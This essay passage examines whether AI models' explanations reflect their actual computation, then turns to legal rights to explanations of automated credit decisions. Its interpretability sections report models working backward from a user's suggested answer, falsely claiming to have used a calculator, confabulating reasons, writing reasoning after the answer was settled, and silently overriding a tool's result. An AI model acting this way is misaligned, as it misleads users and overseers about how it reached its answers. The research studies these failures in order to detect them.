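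Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying the one. It learned to add through adjustments that made its predictions more accurate, and that process did not require it to carry the one.

The last-digit features were also active in text that contained no written sums. One was active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started after 1959, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is labelled correctly.

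The model's explanation still justifies the answer, because a reader can follow the carrying and confirm that the sum is 95. But she would be wrong to infer that the model used that method, or that its mistakes on other sums would be like those of someone who forgets to carry.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a user's hint changed an answer. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned getting 4 when working it out by hand. The model can't compute that cosine directly. In its written reasoning, it gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4.

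In the graph, features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to the step that would lead to it. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

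They compared this with a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem shows the model computing the root of 64, and its answer was correct whatever the user suggested. In a third case, the model had to find the cosine of the same large number without a suggested answer. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation.

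These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also chose the cosine problems with a clear idea of what they would find. Someone who wants to know why an assistant gave particular medical advice usually wouldn't have a clear idea of what to expect.

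The substitute model also has two large gaps. It doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference but can't be interpreted. It also copies the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, without explaining it, so the graph can't show why the model drew on the user's 4 at all. Because of these gaps, even if a graph of the medicines answer contained no link from "worried" to "no", the word could still have affected the answer through attention or through activations that the substitute didn't reproduce.

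### When the answer is already settled

Tracing a single answer takes a lot of expert work. Probes take much less effort to run, so researchers can apply them throughout thousands of words of reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate when DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final choice in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, made the model answer immediately, and had a different language model judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

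Ordinary probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance. The probes that worked had learned which earlier tokens to give more weight. A failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information, because a better probe might find it.

On MMLU, where most questions need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the model reading the text was. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, at least for R1. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the model reading the text improved. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

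In 215 of R1's 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe gave one answer at least a 90% chance throughout. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. That term may be too strong, because someone who is 90% sure of an answer can still have a good reason to check it. In their own example of genuine reasoning, a question about the programming language Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that was right only for an older version. R1 then wrote about the difference between versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer.

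The paper's abstract also overstates one result. It reports that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. But R1 produced 2.0 such steps per 100 in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per 100 in the others. These steps also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

Stopping early gives the best evidence that much of the text was unnecessary. Taking the probe's answer as soon as it reached 95% confidence kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. So even on GPQA's harder questions, much of the reasoning came after the probe could predict an answer that was usually as good as the final one.

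### Planting a concept

Researchers use probes and graphs to interpret a network from the outside. A model's own account of its activations would be more convenient if it were reliable. To test its reliability, researchers need to know what is in the activations before they ask the model about them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) does this by inserting known content into the activations.

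For a word such as "bread", Lindsey records a model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then tells the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, adds the bread pattern while the model is responding, and asks whether it detects an injected thought.

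With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. None of the commercial Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To check whether the injected patterns simply made the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions with the answer "no", and the number of "yes" answers didn't rise.

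In successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept to it. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* verifies only that the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly. The model may have made up its further remark that a thought about shouting felt "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. The researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say the word. Claude usually answered that it was an accident. When they also planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude more often said the word was intentional and gave a reason for having thought of it. The claim about intention depended on the activations, as an accurate self-report should,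 but Claude had made up the reason.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the planting test on open models and also found moderate detection with no false alarms. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an average detection rate of 38.2% over 500 concepts. This isn't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which counted only cases where the model also named the concept. The paper reports that Gemma named the right concept in about half to two-thirds of its detections, which would put full successes at roughly 18–25%.

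Detection rates also varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It easily detected garlic and thunderstorms but never detected irony, karma or pillows. Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best with abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal". A model's report of nothing unusual is therefore very weak evidence that nothing unusual is there.

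Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the successes in Lindsey's test mean, because "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. These models seem to detect something unusual but not its source. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

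Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers predicted these labels as well using only the numbers that represent the input words, before any layer had processed them. A model could therefore pass those tests using the input words, without access to its later activations.

Training can improve the reports. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report planted concepts, including some it had not been trained on. But Singh and colleagues point out that such training may teach a trick for one task instead of revealing a general ability. Explaining an answer also requires much more than naming a planted word. To explain its answer, the model that added 36 and 59 would have had to report several processes running at once, none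 of which resembled the explanations in its training text.

### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, as in *Activation Oracles* (2025). For example, they could give it the activations from the medicines answer and ask whether the user seemed anxious.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns a list of activations, h, into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list, ĥ, as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as the share of variation that the pair recovers:

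share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the lists, so the score is 0 for always guessing that average and 1 for a perfect copy. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could score well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

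The descriptions helped to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 reported a different number from the one its code tool returned. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with the tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had drawn on that earlier result. An attribution graph of the kind used for 36 + 59 also showed an early calculation of 491, which influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

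### Checking the descriptions

The researchers needed that second method because the descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims were more often right when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

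A reader can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but she has nothing to compare with its claims about what the model was "thinking", which are the ones she needs. Editing a description of the model's activations provides a partial test. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. The description had evidently captured something that affected the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

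Activation oracles need checking for similar reasons. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" may mean only that the oracle can't put the concept into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence carries almost no information about whether its answer is right. Leading questions make the answers even harder to trust, because an oracle asked whether the user was anxious can produce a plausible "yes" from the question alone.

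Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward true claims and penalise false ones in the autoencoders' descriptions. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. When they did it only in a short final phase, the claims became substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal the cause of a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Sometimes the mark caused the model's mistake, and sometimes the model gave the same wrong answer without the mark. A judge read a description of the activations at the last mark and had to decide whether the mark had caused the mistake. The judge's score improved early in training, then stopped improving, and none of the changes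 to the method helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same limit in behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

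They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes it had only the transcript, and sometimes it also had a tool for reading activations (an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a list of active features). None of the tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better ways to use them.

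The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but for edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% stated that one caused the other. A description of the medicines answer might therefore mention a worried user and a cautious reply without saying whether the worry caused the caution. Probes have the same limitation, though their results are harder to read.

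### Who can use this evidence

These methods are most useful to developers, who have access to the network and can investigate what the methods suggest. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of the activations showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to search the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. Because the faulty data confirmed the suspicion, the descriptions could be useful even if many of their details were wrong.

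Researchers outside the companies can do similar work on open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a collaboration between Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of networks. Visitors to the site can generate descriptions for some open models. The computation required still limits how much anyone can cover. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

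The woman asking about her two medicines can't do any of this, because a commercial assistant doesn't show her its activations and she would need training to interpret them. If the company told her that its probes had found no effect of her tone, she would have to trust its choice of probe and its reading of the result. She can more easily ask again without the word "worried". Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost them about one or two dollars.

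An independent auditor with access to the network could do more, but only if the right records exist. To examine why an insurer's system refused a claim last year, the auditor would need the exact version of the model that made the decision and its full input, including any text the applicant never saw. She could then recompute the activations and test whether changing the postcode, or the activations that represent it, changes the decision. If the insurer has since replaced the model and kept only the refusal letter, she cannot run these tests.

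## Decisions about people and the reasons the law requires

An auditor with access to a network may be able to rerun a decision, but the person it concerns usually has only the letter announcing it. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan. She needs to know the true grounds, because if the program rejected her because of her postcode, the bank may have wronged her. She needs a way to contest errors, since the missed payments on her file may belong to someone with the same name. She also needs to know what would have changed the result, so that she can decide whether to pay off a credit card or try another lender.

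A letter can meet one of these needs without meeting the others. "We refused because of your debt record" could be true, but she can't spot a debt that isn't hers unless she can see which debts the bank counted. "You would have got the loan with another £3,000 of income" gives her something to aim for, but it wouldn't show her if the program had misread her payslip and she already earned that much.

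### Dividing a score among its causes

Most credit scores come from statistical models that turn a list of details into a number, not from language models. A feature attribution method divides that number among the details. Suppose the bank's program gives a risk score, where higher is worse. An engineer computes the applicant's score with neither, one or both of two details, and fills in a typical applicant's values for whatever she leaves out:

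| What the program knows about the applicant | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither detail | 0 |
| Her low income | 10 |
| Her debt record | 20 |
| Both | 40 |

It isn't obvious how many of the 40 points to blame on income. Income adds 10 points if it comes first, but 20 if it comes after the debt record. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same problem in 1953, when he asked how a group of players should divide what they had won together. He averaged each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join:

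φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of detail i, n is the number of details, and v(S) is the score when the program knows only the details in the group S. The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the details in S come before i. With two details, each order has a weight of ½:

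- income = ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 15
- debt record = ½ × (20 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 25

The shares add up to 40. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that always divides the whole amount, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never contributes, and makes a player's share of two combined games equal the sum of their shares in each. Lundberg and Lee adapted the formula to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and their method, SHAP, became one of the most popular ways to explain a model's predictions. Thirty details can form about a billion groups, so software usually works from a sample of them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

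With a typical income, the applicant would have scored 20 instead of 40, because her debt record alone scores 20. She could easily misread "Income: 15" as meaning that her score would have fallen by only 15. Ten of her 40 points arise only when a low income and a bad debt record occur together, and the formula splits those ten evenly between the two. The split is fair, but a letter that gives only the two shares omits the effect of the combination.

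### Attribution methods disagree

The shares also depend on what the engineer fills in for a missing detail. Suppose a different program reads income but not the postcode. The applicant's low income puts her 10 points above the average score, and everyone else in her postcode has the same income. To find out what the postcode contributes by itself, the engineer has to fill in an income.

If she draws incomes from all the bank's applicants, the postcode gets 0 points and income gets 10. If she draws them only from people in the applicant's postcode, the postcode alone predicts the extra 10 points, and Shapley's formula gives 5 to each detail. The 0 is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the program used the postcode. The 5 might help an investigator find out whether the rule disadvantages one neighbourhood more than others, but the applicant would be wrong to conclude from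 it that the bank had used her postcode.

Other methods use different calculations. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of an application and fits a simple weighted sum to the program's responses. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on four sets of data, including one of loan applicants and one of criminal defendants. The methods often gave different results for which details mattered most, how those details ranked, and whether a detail had raised or lowered the result. Data scientists who faced such conflicts tended to settle them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

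Attribution methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong. But it lets a bank choose the method that produces the letter it is most comfortable sending. A developer can even build a model so that attribution methods hide a biased rule.

### What would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Researchers use counterfactuals to test a model's account of itself, but here the counterfactual is the explanation. The bank looks for the smallest change to the application that would have produced a different decision. In symbols, it looks for an altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

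λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the program, and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The term d(x, x′) measures how far the altered application, x′, is from the real one, and λ is a number large enough to bring the new score close to y′. Wachter and colleagues scale each change by how much that detail normally varies between people, so that a pound of income doesn't count as much as a missed payment.

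Suppose the bank refuses anyone with 30 or more points, so it refuses the earlier applicant, who scored 40. She would have scored 20 with a typical income and 10 with a typical debt record, so either change alone would have got her the loan. If the cut-off were 15, only the typical debt record would have been enough. The Shapley shares are 15 for income and 25 for debt in both cases. She can't work out from them which change would have been enough, because the formula doesn't use the cut-off.

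A counterfactual is also easier to verify. Anyone with access to the program can enter the altered application and see whether it passes, but there is no comparable test of "income: 15". And a counterfactual doesn't require the bank to publish its formula, which was part of the appeal for Wachter and colleagues.

But there are usually many counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which to send. If a different postcode would also have got her the loan, a letter that mentions only her debt record is true but leaves out what she most needs to know. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) list further problems in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A change to the data may not correspond to anything a person can do, and changing one detail in real life often changes others. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, she will have spent less time with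 her employer, which may count against her. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies.

### The procedure "actually applied"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision.

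The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the non-binding introduction, but in neither article. Legal scholars argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman known in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency claimed that any further information was a trade secret.

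The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the refusal was based on a different score from the one the agency sent her, the agency had to explain the score used for the refusal. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation had to be faithful, so a plausible explanation that would have justified the same refusal was not enough.

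The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency assigned to each of her details, and a year of scores produced by the same rule. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow them. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

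According to the ruling, people are owed an explanation so that they can contest decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to check that the explanation is accurate, and the ruling doesn't guarantee her that. She can check her own data. If the rest involves trade secrets or other people's data, the company must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Checking that the explanation matches how the decision was made therefore falls largely to officials.

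An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but she then had to wait more than five years for the Court of Justice to say what she was entitled to.

A bank might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve every refusal, so that no decision is "solely" automated. An earlier ruling limits this tactic. As Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects About Automated Decisions* explains, the Court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 would probably still not apply if the employee gave real weight to other evidence.

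### A right that has started without its definitions

The EU's AI Act fills part of that gap, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone whom such a decision significantly harms can require the organisation that used the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to certain high-risk uses, and only where no other EU law already gives the same right. The trade body Leaseurope notes that these uses include judging people's creditworthiness.

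It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the European Union published in July 2026, postponed much of the chapter on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed parts include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. For credit scoring, these rules now start on 2 December 2027.

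Article 86 gives an applicant whom a bank refuses today a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't yet apply. She probably can't use the right until December 2027. Even then, the Omnibus exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps its old program may not have to give her an explanation under this article. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies, since the legislators postponed other parts of the Act but not this one.

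It is also unclear how much detail the article requires. "The main elements of the decision" must presumably be the real ones, but a bank could describe them loosely. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, Europe's largest consumer organisation, argues that the standard from CK's case should apply here too. BEUC wants explanations to contain enough information for a person to recognise a violation and complain about it, and it asks the EU for guidelines to that effect.

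### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

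Under the official interpretation of the rule, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to list it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. According to the interpretation, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

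The regulation also lets the lender choose how to pick the principal reasons from a score. One acceptable method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified, and another compares her with all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same person, just as different attribution methods can. The applicant with 40 points would probably receive a letter that names her income and her debt record. The letter would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her that the combination had lowered her score by ten points, or that fixing either one would have been enough for her to qualify.

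The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how the rule applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they couldn't use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, from 2023, it warned them not to tick the closest item on the government's sample form if that wasn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

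Regulation B still applies and has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't work out why its model rejected an applicant breaks the rule. The regulator has withdrawn the documents in which it stated this. Lawyers can still use them in lawsuits, as the NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains, but a court may give them less weight.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have made companies state the reasons for adverse decisions and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one about "automated decision-making technology" (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused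 on Transparency*, 2026).

Colorado's law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including those about loans. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* summarises the duties. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must give the person a plain-language description of the technology's role. The person can ask for the personal data the system used, have factual errors corrected, and request a meaningful review by a human.

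A description of the technology's role could be as thin as "our software scored your application and an employee relied on the score". That is faithful and clear, but it gives no reason for the refusal. Much will depend on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant can't sue under it. Creditors also get special accommodations, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

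| Law | Must the account be faithful? | Must it be understandable? | Can the person contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, it must describe what the company actually did | Yes | Yes, with human intervention |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, but only about the system's role and the main elements | Yes | Not under this article, but she can complain to an authority |
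| Regulation B | Yes, for the principal reasons | Partly, since the reasons must be specific but need no elaboration | Not under this rule, though other US law lets her dispute errors in a credit report |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Only about the technology's role, unless the new rules add more | Yes | Yes, through correction and human review |

None of these laws lets one applicant find out whether the bank treats a whole group unfairly. Her letter might correctly give her debt record as the reason for refusal, but only a comparison of thousands of files would show that the bank accepts the same record from applicants in richer postcodes. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that individual explanations are the best remedy for people harmed by algorithms, who mostly want the decision corrected, and favoured giving outside auditors more power.

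### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks most of these difficulties are avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that organisations should use models simple enough for people to read. The bank in the example could publish its whole rule: 10 points for a low income, 20 for a bad debt record, 10 more if both apply, and no loan at 30 points or above. The applicant could then work out, without Shapley's formula, why the bank refused her and what would have changed the result.

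Rudin mainly objects to explaining a complex model afterwards because the explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, the bank could use it instead of the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

Rudin calls it largely a myth that complex models are more accurate when each entry in the data already means something, such as an income or a number of missed payments. One of the paper's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

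There is also a theoretical reason to expect simple rules to do well. For many problems, a very large number of models are almost equally accurate, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Rudin proposes that organisations should not use a black box for an important decision if an interpretable model performs as well. Companies have little incentive to look for an interpretable model, because it is hard to charge for a simple rule.

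A readable rule can still be unjust. The arrest rule openly treats young men worse than young women, and a defendant may think that wrong even if the rule predicts well. But everyone can see what the rule does and argue about it, which is harder with COMPAS. Loan applicants may also try to game a published rule. Some ways of gaming it, such as paying off debts, are what the lender wants, while others, such as moving money between accounts for a week, would make the score less accurate.

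Rudin's argument is weakest for text and images, where a single word or pixel means little by itself. Nobody has a short, readable rule for interpreting an applicant's letter about why she missed three payments. A bank could use a language model to extract facts from the letter, such as the dates of an illness, and then apply a published rule to them. The extraction would still be opaque, but the applicant could compare the extracted facts with her letter and correct them. This works only if the decision can rest on facts that somebody listed in advance, but the reason for reading letters is that some applicants' circumstances aren't on the list.

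### Do people meet the standard?

A human loan officer might do no better at explaining a refusal. In an experiment from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They said they chose on quality, and nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible reason, much as an outside observer might.

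The shoppers' explanations resemble the reply of the model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. If we accept such explanations from people, it may be unfair to expect more of machines, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). A judge gives reasons, such as the seriousness of the offence, and nobody asks for a record of the activity in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think people who demand to see an algorithm's inner workings overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Zerilli and colleagues would ask an AI system for the same kind of reasons we accept from a person.

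Only some of the laws above apply a double standard to people and machines. Under Regulation B, a loan officer who decides by judgement must also state the factors he actually considered. Article 22 of the GDPR does treat machines differently, since it covers only decisions made without real human involvement.

One reason to ask more of machines than of people is that a machine's fault can affect many more decisions. A prejudiced loan officer affects the people who come to his desk, but the same fault in a widely used scoring program can lead every bank that buys it to reject the same person. Another reason is that we know roughly how people go wrong, and programs can go wrong in less familiar ways. A manager can suspect that an officer favours people from his old school, but few would think to check whether a misleading variable name or the word "worried" had changed a program's output.

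A program is also much easier to test than a person. To find out whether American employers discriminated by race, Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send out about 5,000 invented CVs. They reported in 2004 that those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls back. The study showed a pattern across employers, but not why any one employer had turned down a particular applicant. A bank can rerun its program on an applicant's file with a different postcode, whereas an officer who has already read the file can't judge it afresh. Expecting the bank to run this test places little burden on it.

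These replies justify more testing of machines, but they don't show that an AI system has to reveal all its inner workings before anyone may use it. Zerilli and colleagues are right that the alternative may be no better. If a bank drops a well-tested program because nobody can fully explain it, the applicant goes back to a loan officer whose stated reasons may be no more faithful, and perhaps nobody has checked that officer's past decisions.

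## How well people check AI justifications

Most people don't check most of what an AI system tells them, and those who do read its reasons sometimes become more convinced of a wrong answer. The woman with the two medicines has to open the link to the hospital page for it to protect her, and the applicant has to compare the refusal letter with her own records to find a mistake.

### How often people open the source

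In a survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they "always" or "often" click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often click through, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). That is about the same as the 44% for users of search engines.

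The 42% figure is self-reported, and people who get news from chatbots follow the news unusually closely. Even among those who click through, the most common reason was to get more detail (51%).

Recorded behaviour shows much less checking. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a results page had an AI summary, participants clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. AI isn't the only cause of the low click rate, as *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier research showing that summaries and snippets on results pages can reduce clicks.

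Chatbot users seem to check somewhat more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a user study in which people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of the systems studied. Satisfaction was high across systems, even those with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

Skipping a check can be sensible when a wrong answer would do little harm. Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong and each check takes two minutes. A user who checks everything spends an average of 40 minutes for each wrong answer she catches. That is too long to spend on film release dates, but well worth it when a wrong answer could put her in hospital.

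### A citation can reassure without being read

Citations also affect people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the links were taken at random from other participants' questions.

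People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised the ratings more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The relevant citations were post-rationalised, because the software found them by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer.

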